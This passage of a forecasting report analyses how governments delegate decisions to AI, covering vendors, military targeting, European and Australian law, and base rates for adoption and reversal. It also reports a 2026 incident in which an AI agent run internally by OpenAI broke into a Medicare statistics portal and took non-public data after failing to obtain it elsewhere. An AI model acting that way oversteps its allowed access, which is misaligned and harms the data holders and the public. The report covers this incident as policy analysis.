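Individual officials can hand over authority without any decision by their agency. A caseworker who drafts decision letters with a chatbot may correct every draft at first and eventually read only the first paragraph. Surveys show widespread personal use of AI among public workers, but they can't show how often that use affects decisions about people.

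A few judges have told the public that they used AI in their work. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, report that a Colombian judge was the first to use AI openly in making a ruling, in 2023. A year later, Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, began asking AI models for second opinions on the ordinary meaning of words in statutes. Schneier and Sanders note that a judge may have no duty to disclose AI use, and they suspect that the known cases are a small fraction of the total.

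A judge who consults an AI model about a word still makes the decision, so on the scale used here the model only informs. If the judge asked for the outcome, the model's role could become recommending, but nobody outside the court would see the difference, and the share of automated decisions would stay at zero. The effect on reversals is also small, because an agency can't withdraw a system it never adopted. It can only forbid the practice, which would be hard to enforce.

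### Better and cheaper models

Prabhakar and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of using a model of a given ability fell more than 280-fold in the two years to late 2024. That drop matters less for most government decisions than its size suggests. Suppose an official's work on a claim costs £20 and a model can process the same file for 50p. Automating would already save the agency £19.50 per claim, and a 280-fold price cut would save only about 50p more. If the agency hasn't automated at 50p, something other than the model's price is holding it back.

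Better models can change which cases are open to automation. The German filter works by comparing amounts with limits. It can't read a doctor's letter or judge whether a lease is genuine, and agencies whose officials must read documents have automated more slowly. Models that read such documents reliably would raise the ceiling of the S-curve. In the Baden-Württemberg projection, raising the ceiling from 60 to 100 per cent moved the date when software settles half of cases from 2041 to 2036. Better models may also lead officials to check less, as Aghion and Tirole's model implies.

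Drawing on recent studies of digital government, Xavier (2026) argues in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that the quality of the models isn't the main constraint, and that agencies benefit from AI only when they also change their routines, structures and culture. The paper has no new data, but its argument fits the German record, in which software that existed in 2008 took until 2024 to settle one in six cases. The argument also explains why a forecaster shouldn't shorten every lag in proportion to progress in AI. If a ten-year project includes two years of building software, making the software instantly available saves only those two years. AI could also shorten the other eight if agents took over the reorganising, testing and data cleaning, but that would be a bigger change than a better model for reading claims.

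### Vendors

Robert Opp, chief digital officer of the UN Development Programme, writes in a foreword to the index by Adams and colleagues that governments rarely adopt AI through a single national decision. AI use builds up through procurement, suppliers' platforms and office software, and often falls outside formal rules on AI. A supplier may add an AI function to a product an agency already uses, and the agency may never list it in a register.

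Bulk buying speeds up delegation to AI. GSA's OneGov programme negotiates discounts for the whole federal government, and by May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI products through it. According to Nextgov, those orders made the products available to almost 3.4 million users. People with access may not use the products, and those who do may not delegate decisions to them, so the figure is evidence only about adoption.

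How a government pays its vendors can also affect the decisions. Schneier and Sanders describe a programme in Medicare, the US health insurance scheme for older people, that pays companies for using AI to reject requests for treatment the programme regards as wasteful. Critics call it a bounty on denying care. The agency that runs Medicare says licensed clinicians make the final refusals, so formally the software only recommends. But the clinicians' employer earns more when they refuse, so it has little reason to encourage them to disagree with the software. Robodebt and MiDAS, which wrongly took money from people, ended within four years. A contract that pays for refusals pushes a system towards the same kind of error, so it should raise a forecaster's estimate of how likely both adoption and reversal are.

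Pressures like these often arrive together. GSA had a presidential order, staff cuts and discounted software within the same year and a half. These were largely one policy, and the rise in AI use at GSA is one piece of evidence for its effect, so a forecaster should make one adjustment, perhaps a large one. If each pressure seemed to justify raising the yearly chance of adoption by half, three separate adjustments would multiply it by almost 3.4.

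### Rivalry between states and decisions in war

Armies, unlike tax offices, risk an enemy acting first if they delay. If one army chooses targets in minutes, its rivals have a reason to stop spending hours on the task, even if their lawyers object. This is the competition mechanism from research on policy diffusion, with much higher stakes than lottery revenue.

The best-documented example is Maven, a US military system that Palantir leads. It combines satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence, classifies objects on the battlefield and suggests strike options. According to the Independent Media Institute, an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Wired that targeting output had risen from fewer than 100 a day before Maven to more than 5,000 a day during the 2026 war with Iran. These figures come from one official and may include suggestions that commanders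 rejected.

Maven recommends targets and people approve them. At 5,000 targets a day, 100 officers who each spent eight hours a day on review would have less than ten minutes per target, compared with eight hours at 100 targets a day. In ten minutes, an officer can do useful checking on a simple target but very little on a complicated one. In this case, rivalry raises the number of targets each person must approve, so effective authority can shift to the system even if no army ever lets a machine decide alone.

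Vendors can refuse military work, but one refusal may change little. Google withdrew from Maven in 2018 after employees protested, and the programme continued with other contractors. The Pentagon has asked for $54 billion in its 2027 budget for autonomous and remotely operated systems. Many of those systems will still have a human operator, so the request shows intent but doesn't measure delegation.

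International rules will not constrain delegation to AI soon. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat, a news outlet, experts have two years to draw up a text, and governments haven't settled whether it will be binding. The US had proposed a slower path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. A forecast for 2028 should therefore assume no binding treaty in force, since a text finished on time in November 2028 would still need signatures and ratification. A text that defines meaningful human control could influence armies before a treaty takes effect by giving their lawyers a standard to cite.

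### What European law allows

The best-known legal limit on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover explicit consent, contracts that require such a decision, and decisions authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards. Governments mostly rely on national law, as Germany does for automated tax assessment, so Article 22 usually means that a state's parliament has to legislate first.

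In a December 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the European Court of Justice widened what counts as an automated decision. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It essentially looked at who holds effective authority, so a government agency can't escape Article 22 of the GDPR by having a clerk sign whatever a risk score implies.

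A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian who was refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a formula alone isn't enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

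Both cases involved private companies, but the GDPR also binds public authorities, except in areas such as defence and policing, which has its own directive. The rulings probably slow the adoption of opaque scoring systems and give claimants better grounds to challenge them. Their effect on reversals is still unproven. The Dutch court that ended SyRI relied on the European Convention on Human Rights and didn't need Article 22.

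The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the UK's version of the rule. Since February 2026 it has generally permitted automated decisions, provided that organisations tell people about them and let them object, contest the result and obtain human intervention. The older restrictions still apply to decisions that use sensitive information such as health data. British officials could therefore automate decisions on parking permits much more easily than decisions on disability benefits, which depend on medical evidence. A single forecast for "UK benefits" would miss this difference.

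Legal permission alone may not do much to raise the share of cases decided automatically. Germany's 2016 act made fully automated tax assessment lawful, yet in the two years afterwards the automatic share in Baden-Württemberg grew at the same underlying rate as over the whole period from 2008 to 2022. The data show no jump, though they are too sparse to rule out a small effect.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits or help examine visa and asylum applications. Providers must manage risks, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Prabhakar and colleagues report that Regulation 2026/1744 revised the schedule, and National Law Review gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date covers AI built into regulated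 products such as medical devices, so the delay for most government decisions is 16 months.

The delay could speed adoption slightly, because agencies can launch systems before the duties apply, or slow it if officials wait to learn what the technical standards will require. Neither effect is likely to be large in tax, where the duties would probably not apply to a filter that follows rules written by people. More generally, rules may have little effect in practice. Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation in only 55 per cent of cases where a country had an active framework for responsible AI, and only 28 of the 135 countries had independent oversight bodies.

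### Decisions that no official made

Automation also raises the question of whether a computer's output counts as an official decision. In 2018 Australia's Federal Court heard the case of a taxpayer, Pintarich, who had received a computer-generated letter from the tax office that appeared to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000 as full payment, including interest. He paid, and the tax office then demanded more interest. Two of the three judges held that the letter was not a decision to cancel the interest, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The third judge disagreed, partly because computers were making more and more decisions and the law would have to adapt.

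The ruling helped the government in that case, but the same reasoning could hurt it in others. If a decision requires a mental process, a demand for money that no official considered might not be a decision either, and the recipient might not owe anything. Australia's constitution lets people ask the High Court for orders against "an officer of the Commonwealth", but a person whose claim was refused by software may struggle to identify the officer.

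Legislatures can remove much of this doubt by writing a rule in advance. Germany's Fiscal Code treats the state's will as formed when the machine finishes processing. Australian statutes often let a minister or agency head arrange for a program to make decisions, then treat its output as that person's own. So the argument is strongest where software has taken over decisions without a statute authorizing it. A forecaster can check for such a clause before an agency launches a system. If the clause is missing, a court is more likely to end the system, and the agency is more likely to wait for parliament.

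### Australia permits first and adds safeguards later

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) shows how fast a government can move to permit automated decisions. With the scheme's costs growing rapidly, an amending bill sought to "allow for the use of automated decision making", along with protections, according to the Australian Government's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026). The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) objected that the bill expressly covered decisions involving discretion and evaluative judgement, such as how much support a disabled person needs. The bill required the government to issue guidance on automation but did not specify what the guidance should say.

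On 29 May the Human Technology Institute (2026), a research centre at the same university, told parliament that the bill offered minor safeguards on notice and transparency while weakening protections for human discretion and oversight. Parliament passed the bill on 19 August, according to the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026). *NDIS Bill 2026 passes into law* (2026), by Plan Partners, a company that manages participants' funding, reports that amendments gave participants a right to have a person review automated decisions. The government's summary of the amendments it moved on 18 August doesn't mention that right, so a forecaster should confirm it in the act.

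The new law also makes the scheme easier to automate. From January 2028, access will depend on a standardised assessment of what a person can do, and software can process standard answers more easily than doctors' letters. Robodebt seems to have influenced other parts of the law. The agency must now tell people that they have a debt and why, and participants have 28 days to respond before it says whether it will recover the money.

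General safeguards have taken much longer. In July 2023 the royal commission on Robodebt recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. A public consultation drew over 40 submissions, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform*. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Attorney-General is responsible for developing the framework, but by September 2026 there was still no law.

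On 7 September the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would require human oversight of high-risk automated decisions, including the power to override them. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes an algorithm that had the final say on older people's care funding "for the best part of a year", and staff could not override its mistakes. Complaints accumulated, the ombudsman began an investigation, and after a revolt in the Senate the government let staff correct results, but only those that are "clearly incorrect". Chaney is arguing for her own bill, so her account isn't neutral, but the dates are still useful because this system gained human review in about a year, whereas Robodebt ran for nearly four. The government is unlikely to support her bill because it is preparing its own safeguards, according to *Push for path to appeal computer determined health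 care* (2026).

One safeguard does have a date. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act, including most federal agencies, must describe their automated decisions in their privacy policies. Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making* lists what they must disclose:

- the kinds of personal information the programs use
- the kinds of decisions made solely by a program
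- the kinds of decisions for which a program does something "substantially and directly related" to making them

The duty applies to decisions that could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests. Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act* notes that it covers decisions made after that date even if the agency collected the data earlier. The privacy regulator, the OAIC, was still consulting on its guidance in May, when it published its *ADM Issues Paper* (2026).

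The distinction between decisions a program makes alone and those it contributes to roughly matches the one between software that decides and software that recommends. Few other countries publish this breakdown. Agencies will have to list the kinds of decision but not the number of cases, so the policies can show whether agencies have adopted automation but not what share of cases it handles. The regulator has gone further in its advice on freedom of information, urging agencies to publish a list of the decisions they automate, with examples, according to Mondaq's *Automated decision-making and public reporting*. Saving copies of the policies from the first weeks would give a forecaster a baseline. Disclosure might later raise the reversal rate by telling people that they have something to challenge, though there can be no evidence of this yet.

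### The Medicare breach

The most prominent AI incident involving a government in 2026 had little to do with delegated decisions. On 19 June an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent was researching medical spending and had failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but didn't email the responsible agency until 10 September. The agency noticed the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard after nine days. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent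 had reached patient records.

In September the Australian government was already considering whether to require AI companies to report security breaches, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). In November it announced an AI safety regulator that could fine companies for breaking safety rules, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one to consider criminal penalties for serious breaches. It plans to legislate in 2027. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether the intrusion had broken any existing law.

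All of this targets companies that build AI. The announced measures place no new limits on agencies that use software to decide cases, and the act permitting automated decisions in the NDIS, passed three weeks before OpenAI's email, stayed in place. Chaney introduced her bill three days before that email, so the breach can't have prompted it. The breach may even encourage some government use of AI, since the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the state needed to be able to use the technology to find vulnerabilities before others did.

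The legal response in the US also concentrates on developers. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had endangered the public by developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*. Such cases could slow agencies that planned to build on frontier models by making the models more expensive or harder to get, but that effect would be indirect and would take years. An agency's own agent exposing people's records or paying out the wrong benefits would affect delegation much more directly.

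### Elections and polls

AI was a newly prominent issue in the US midterm elections of November 2026, when the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. Software that decides benefit or visa cases was not among the main themes. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, although campaign groups that favour AI safety did better than the industry's.

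The new Congress takes over in January 2027, and WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. These could expose federal systems that the inventories describe poorly, which would raise the chance of a reversal. A new statute limiting federal use of AI is less likely before 2029, because it would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and his administration has been promoting adoption.

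Polls suggest that people are uneasy about governments automating decisions. In Chaney's survey of about 760 residents of her constituency, more than 80 per cent were uncomfortable with automated government decisions that affect them, and almost as many wanted compulsory rules. People who answer an MP's survey on automation are more likely than others to be worried about it, though. The Independent Media Institute cites a 2025 Cornell University article that found mixed support among Americans for government use of AI, with less acceptance for high-stakes decisions.

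Even a perfectly representative poll would be a weak predictor of reversal. People can dislike automated decisions in general and still be happy with a tax refund that arrives in a week. Australians had reason to distrust automation after Robodebt, yet their parliament has since extended automation to disability support. Past systems ended mostly because of organised pressure from people those systems had harmed, with help from courts, journalists or legislators. A forecaster would learn more from counting complaints about a specific system than from a national poll on AI.

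### Drivers and signs

The evidence ratings below describe how well each driver's effect on *decisions* is documented. Its effect on the use of AI is often better documented. Rows about public pressure also draw on the record of withdrawn systems.

| Driver | Direction | Strength of evidence | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backlogs and staff cuts | Raise the share of cases settled by machine, or weaken checking | Moderate on direction, weak on size | Cases per official rising while waiting times fall |
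| Orders from the top | Raise adoption quickly, until a successor revokes them | Strong for staff use, weak for decisions | Deadlines that name a type of case |
| Officials' own use of AI | Shifts effective authority | Weak | How often officials change a drafted decision |
| Cheaper models | Little effect where a query already costs much less than an official's time | Weak | Agencies citing price as the reason for a launch |
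| Better models | Raise the ceiling on the share of cases | Weak so far | Automation of cases that depend on documents |
| Vendors | Raise adoption; payment for refusals also raises the chance of reversal | Moderate for adoption, weak for reversal | Contract terms that link payment to outcomes |
| Rivalry in war | Raises the number of decisions per person | Moderate, from few sources | Targets approved per officer per day |
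| Laws that permit automation | Raise adoption, with no clear jump in the share of cases | Moderate | A clause treating a program's output as an official's decision |
| Article 22 and its case law | Delays adoption until parliament legislates; helps challengers | Moderate for adoption, weak for reversal | Court rulings on scores used by public agencies |
| Postponed AI Act duties | Unclear, probably a small rise in adoption | Weak | Launches in benefits and migration before December 2027 |
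| Disclosure rules | May raise the chance of reversal | None yet | Australian privacy policies after 10 December 2026 |
| Incidents caused by AI companies | Little direct effect on agencies' own systems | Weak, mainly one case | New rules that name government agencies as well as developers |
| Elections and general polls | Small effect, mostly through investigations | Weak | Hearings about a named benefit or visa system |
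| Errors that cost people money | Raise the chance of reversal, or of added human review | The strongest here for reversal, though from selected cases | Ombudsman investigations, test cases and complaints per thousand decisions |

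## Whether past technologies are a fair guide to AI

The base rates for voting machines, traffic cameras and German tax software come from technologies that each did one job. A single AI model can read a lease, draft a refusal letter and check a tax return, so some writers expect governments to hand over decisions much faster than those rates suggest. Others expect laws, budgets and office habits to slow AI as they slowed earlier technologies. A forecaster has to decide which view to start from, because adjusting for backlogs or elections can't correct a starting rate that is several times too low or too high.

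### The case for using old rates

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI's largest economic and social effects will take decades. They describe new technologies as passing through four stages: researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limit. Narayanan's slides on the paper give radiology as an example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because software would do better within five years. Projections now show the profession growing for decades, and this doesn't seem to be because radiologists still beat AI at any particular skill.

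Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but still think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace. Government has many slow procedures that better models don't remove. According to Brookings, US agencies begin budgeting a year and a half before the fiscal year starts, so money spent at the end of that year follows a plan two and a half years old. An agency that wants to survey the public about a new system may need Paperwork Reduction Act clearance, which takes six to nine months.

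Habits and accountability also slow agencies down. Xavier cites research finding that public bodies put AI either in separate data teams or inside existing departments, and that each arrangement met different obstacles. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) bases a bureaucracy's democratic legitimacy on human officials who answer to elected politicians. It holds that software has no moral status, so people have to remain responsible for what it does. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that even artificial general intelligence doesn't promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

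Software was settling German tax cases years before parliament authorised it, and a single clause dealt with accountability, yet automation still spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be right about the slow pace, but in this case missing data and complicated returns explain more of the delay than the law does.

The hardest objection for Narayanan and Kapoor to answer is that AI agents could do much of the slow work of adoption, such as cleaning data and rewriting old software. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they reply that many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so improving the systems doesn't remove them. This is convincing for notice periods, court cases and elections, but less so for outdated IT and poor data, which the OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* lists among governments' main obstacles.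 They also concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

Rates from past technologies could also become too low for AI if governments reform the slow procedures that produced them. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to reform procedures that hold up useful technology, and they criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed.

### The case for a faster rate

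*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that earlier machines automated narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex work, whereas AI could replace people in nearly all cognitive work. It describes three incentives for states to adopt AI. States that keep relying on people may fall behind rivals. AI can process information around the clock and should eventually cost less than officials. AI appeals to leaders who want control because it doesn't take bribes, build its own power base or refuse orders on principle.

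Kulveit and colleagues also point out that people stop learning a skill once they expect AI to take it over. A benefits agency, for example, could hire and train fewer caseworkers before the software is ready, and would then find it hard to return to manual decisions if the software failed. Electronic voting lasted longest where paper voting had worked badly, so losing a good manual alternative could lower the reversal rate for AI as well.

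These incentives explain why governments might delegate quickly, but a forecaster can't infer how quickly from them or from forecasts of rapid AI progress. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* (2026) reports that Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, estimates that "powerful AI" is one or two years away, and contrasts this timeline with the slowness of governments. Someone can forecast the technology well and its effects badly. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, predicted what AI would look like in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that his predictions about social effects generally had the direction wrong, which he conceded.

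The case for a faster rate therefore depends on four ways in which AI differs from earlier government technology.

**AI can handle many kinds of decision at once.** Most AI uses in the US federal inventory are pilots or not yet deployed, so agencies are trying AI on many tasks without yet giving it authority over many. Tech Policy Press' *Why Generative AI Isn't Transforming Government Yet* makes a similar point about studies of how much public work AI could automate. The Tony Blair Institute, for example, used GPT-4 to judge which tasks were suitable for automation, which is not the same as running a service with it.

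Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they first tested whether AI agents could do open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. Government decisions include both types. Officials can check whether an employer paid a worker's contributions, but they have to use judgement to decide how much support a disabled person needs. If the gap persists, AI will probably spread quickly across the checkable decisions and much more slowly across the rest.

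AI improves within a single budget cycle, which can delay adoption. Brookings warns that a pilot launched today may be obsolete before it reaches full scale, and an agency that restarts its pilot for each better model may never finish one. Rapid improvement helps most when an agency can replace the model without repeating its approvals, but in US agencies a major change to a system typically triggers a new security assessment.

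**Staff can adopt AI without a law.** *Using it, not trusting it* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports on a survey of 130 public sector staff in Scotland, which found AI tools in everyday use although the rules were unclear and trust averaged only 4.5 out of 10. A much larger American survey suggests that AI use is less common. InnovateUS, which trains public servants, asked more than 106,000 people about AI before they took a course. It found that 51 per cent had never used generative AI, and 19 per cent of the non-users weren't sure whether they were allowed to (Blake, 2026, *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports*). People who sign up for training are probably more likely than their colleagues to be beginners, and 130 Scottish staff are too few to represent a country.

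Widespread use can also be shallow. Narayanan's slides cite an estimate that 40 per cent of US adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. Staff are adopting AI much faster than the rates for past technologies would predict, but there is little evidence so far that this has changed who decides cases.

AI can make human review nominal. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI decisions to become too complex for people to review meaningfully, so that the review itself may come to depend on AI. Some human review was already nominal before AI, as the German "wave-through days" show, so a forecaster shouldn't attribute every case to AI. But auditors could read and criticise the limits that the German filter applied, while an official who reviews an AI summary of a 200-page file may have no quick way to find out what it left out.

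This last difference is the best supported of the four. Old rates are little help with it because nobody measured how often past officials overruled their software. Niu suggests signs outsiders could look for, including a thinner record of the evidence behind each decision, fewer on-screen options for the official, and weaker ways to contest the result.

The biggest gap in the argument is that it leaves out opposition. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse, as if societies would lose control without resisting. The Dutch campaign against voting machines and the lawsuits over Robodebt are examples of such resistance. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that companies profiting from AI will spend some of their profits to shape policy and public opinion. Australia's experience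 is consistent with both views, since opponents ended Robodebt and parliament later extended automation to disability support.

Jedlička's objection doesn't support a forecast of steady, slow growth either. Jedlička expects the spread of AI to branch, reverse or jump as people react to it, and to differ between political systems. A forecaster who accepts this should widen the range of possible outcomes in both directions.

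A government can also lose an AI system faster than older software. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and within hours the company disabled them for every customer, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (2026). A foreign ministry that relied on those models to process visas would have had to switch supplier or return to manual work the same day. Under a one-year limit on pauses, a short interruption wouldn't count as a reversal, but a long one could cause many reversals at once, as the Texas ban did when it ended dozens of traffic-camera programmes.

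### Falling behind, then rushing

In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) expects the US government to fall further behind the private sector in adopting AI, and warns that it may then adopt AI in a hurry. Vaintrob blames a shortage of technical staff, complicated procurement, outdated IT, burdensome legal requirements and weak incentives for officials to take risks. Most of these problems are older than AI, so Vaintrob expects them to persist. Pressure to automate would build until a crisis or a change in the administration's priorities led agencies to expand their use of AI quickly and cut corners on testing.

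There is some evidence that the staffing problem has persisted. Brookings counted 318 federal technical job listings that mentioned AI skills in 2024, but only 160 for full-time roles requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and its report in April 2026. However, the rapid rise in AI use at the General Services Administration is evidence against the idea that agencies will keep lagging. Vaintrob said the gap might not widen if AI adoption became a top national priority. That has arguably happened for staff tools, but not for decisions about citizens.

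South Africa's experience suggests that some agencies can adopt automated systems faster than usual in a crisis, although the need to buy software, approve it and train people may limit how much faster. Its emergency grant in the pandemic relied on automated vetting, and because the grant was new, the agency had no established procedure to replace. Rushed adoption is therefore more likely in new programmes than in old ones, where agencies would have to convert existing files and reassign staff. Systems built in a hurry are probably also reversed more often, because agencies have less time to find faults before people go to court, as they did over the South African vetting.

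Vaintrob also considers a future in which the US government never catches up and becomes largely ineffective, and suggests preparing private or foreign alternatives for some of its functions. A forecast that counts only government decisions would show little delegation in that case, even if private AI systems had taken over work that officials used to do.

### How much weight to give a faster rate

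Narayanan and Kapoor write that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale than slightly wrong". A forecaster should therefore keep two scenarios, one with the rates of past technologies and one with a faster rate, and combine the probabilities they give. Averaging the two rates first gives a different and usually overconfident answer.

Suppose a government has been automating one new kind of decision every four years, and in a faster scenario it would automate one a year. The table shows the chances for the next four years, assuming that these changes happen at random, at a constant average rate in each scenario, and that the faster scenario has a weight of 40 per cent.

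| New kinds of decision automated in four years | Old rate | Faster rate | Scenarios combined | Rates averaged first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 2% | 23% | 11% |
| Five or more | under 1% | 37% | 15% | 7% |

Averaging the rates first halves the forecast chance of each extreme outcome, so a forecaster who did that would be too surprised if either nothing or a great deal happened.

The right weight depends on what is being forecast. The weights below are judgements for forecasts that end around 2030, and any of them could reasonably be ten points higher or lower.

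| Quantity | Weight on a faster rate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases settled by machine | 20% | The German share has followed a steady curve, and data and complicated cases still limit it |
| Number of governments that let AI decide some cases alone | 30% | Every ministry can buy similar models at the same time, but many policies never catch on |
| Kinds of decision that one government automates | 40% | An agency no longer needs a separately built system for each kind, though it still needs permission and data |

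These weights don't apply to effective authority. Staff habits can change within months, so a forecaster should allow for much faster change there, which may never appear in official figures.

Vaintrob's argument matters more for long forecasts than for short ones. Suppose, using an invented figure, that there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a crisis or political change moves an agency from the old rate to the faster one. If the faster rate starts with a weight of 20 per cent, the chance that the agency is on it after five years is 1 − 0.8 × 0.95^5, or about 38 per cent. An agency that switches late has less time to automate, but the weight on a faster rate should still usually rise with the length of the forecast.

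### Results by 2028 that would change the weights

The easiest test is the German income-tax share. The 2027 figure should be available by the end of 2028 if the federal government keeps publishing at its recent pace. If the past trend continues, it will be 22 to 24 per cent. A figure of 30 per cent would require the underlying growth rate to double from 2026, and would be evidence for a faster rate. It would be better evidence about AI if the finance ministry confirmed that AI, and not just better fixed rules, had caused the rise.

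Australia's new privacy policies will be useful for tracking how many kinds of decision programs make alone. A researcher could count these at the federal agencies that published full descriptions by mid-2027, then count again at the same agencies at the end of 2028. A rise of less than a quarter would fit the old rates, while a doubling would suggest a faster one. Leaving out agencies that publish late avoids the problem with the Dutch register, where clearing a backlog of descriptions looks like growth.

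The number of governments that give AI systems decision authority is harder to track because nobody keeps a full list. A manageable test is to count how many of the 38 OECD members publicly let an AI system, as opposed to fixed rules, issue final tax, benefit or visa decisions alone. A policy that spread like charter schools would gain about three adopters in its first two years. Fewer than five new adopters by the end of 2028 would fit that pattern, and more than ten would be strong evidence that AI is spreading faster.

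The UAE's target deserves little weight in either direction until there is public evidence about individual decisions. If its AI agents were issuing residence permits and settling tax cases alone by November 2028, this would show that a government with a powerful executive can automate several kinds of decision within about two and a half years. It would be much weaker evidence about countries where a parliament must authorise each kind.

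Vaintrob's prediction would gain support if most agencies changed little and then several launched AI decision systems within a year of the same emergency. Steady adoption without a crisis would count against it, as would a serious crisis that produced no rush. If there is no crisis before 2028, the predicted rush will remain untested.

A forecaster should write down in advance how far each result would move the weights. Suppose the forecaster gives the faster rate a weight of 20 per cent, and a German share of at least 30 per cent is 60 per cent likely under the faster rate and 10 per cent likely under the old one. By Bayes' rule, reaching 30 per cent would raise the faster rate's weight to 60 per cent, and missing it would lower the weight to 10 per cent.

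## A worked forecast from first estimate to final score

This section uses the base rates, adjustments and weights to forecast how widely a new law will spread, whether a government will withdraw a system, and whether the UAE will meet its target. Several of the inputs have no data behind them and are labelled "judgement", so that readers who disagree can substitute their own numbers and redo the calculation.

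### How many states will follow the first

Suppose a US state passes a law letting an AI system approve unemployment-benefit claims without an official reviewing them. How many states will have such a law in force five years later? Laws that cover only systems applying fixed rules don't count, and neither do laws that only let AI recommend approval. If no state ever passes such a law, the five-year period never starts.

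The Bass model gives three possible speeds, each based on a policy that spread among the states. On the fitted curves, charter-school laws had reached about 40 per cent of their eventual adopters after five years, or 16 states. Smoking bans had reached 11 per cent, or 4 states, and motorcycle-helmet laws 99 per cent, or all 50.

All three of those policies caught on, but many ideas don't. Judging by the record of the 43 interstate compacts, the idea has a 53 per cent chance of spreading at all. If it doesn't, the estimate is three states, based on judgement.

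The weights on the three speeds are also judgements. Charter schools get 60 per cent because states chose them freely. Smoking bans get 30 per cent because organised opposition slowed them, and unions or claimants' groups might also slow the handover to AI. Helmet laws get 10 per cent. They spread under federal pressure, which was behind just three of Boushey's 81 policies (about 4 per cent), but the weight is higher than that because every state can buy the same AI system at once, which might have a similar effect.

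| Case | Chance | States after five years | Chance × states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea doesn't catch on | 47% | 3 | 1.4 |
| Spreads like smoking bans | 53% × 30% = 16% | 4 | 0.6 |
| Spreads like charter schools | 53% × 60% = 32% | 16 | 5.1 |
| Spreads like helmet laws | 53% × 10% = 5% | 50 | 2.7 |
| Total | 100% | | 9.8 |

The average is about 10 states, but the most likely results are near 3 or 4, and the next most likely are near 16. The median is about 5, and a reasonable 80 per cent range is 1 to 22.

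The bottom of that range comes from the compacts, since five of the 43 (12 per cent) never had more than one member. The top corrects a flaw in the calculation. The fitted curves start with no adopters, and the charter-school curve takes about a year to reach its first. Counting from the first law instead gives 22 states after five years rather than 16. The forecaster can also give a yes-or-no forecast, which is easier to score. The chance of 10 or more states is about 35 per cent, nearly all of it from the charter-school and helmet cases.

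### Whether a system in use will last five years

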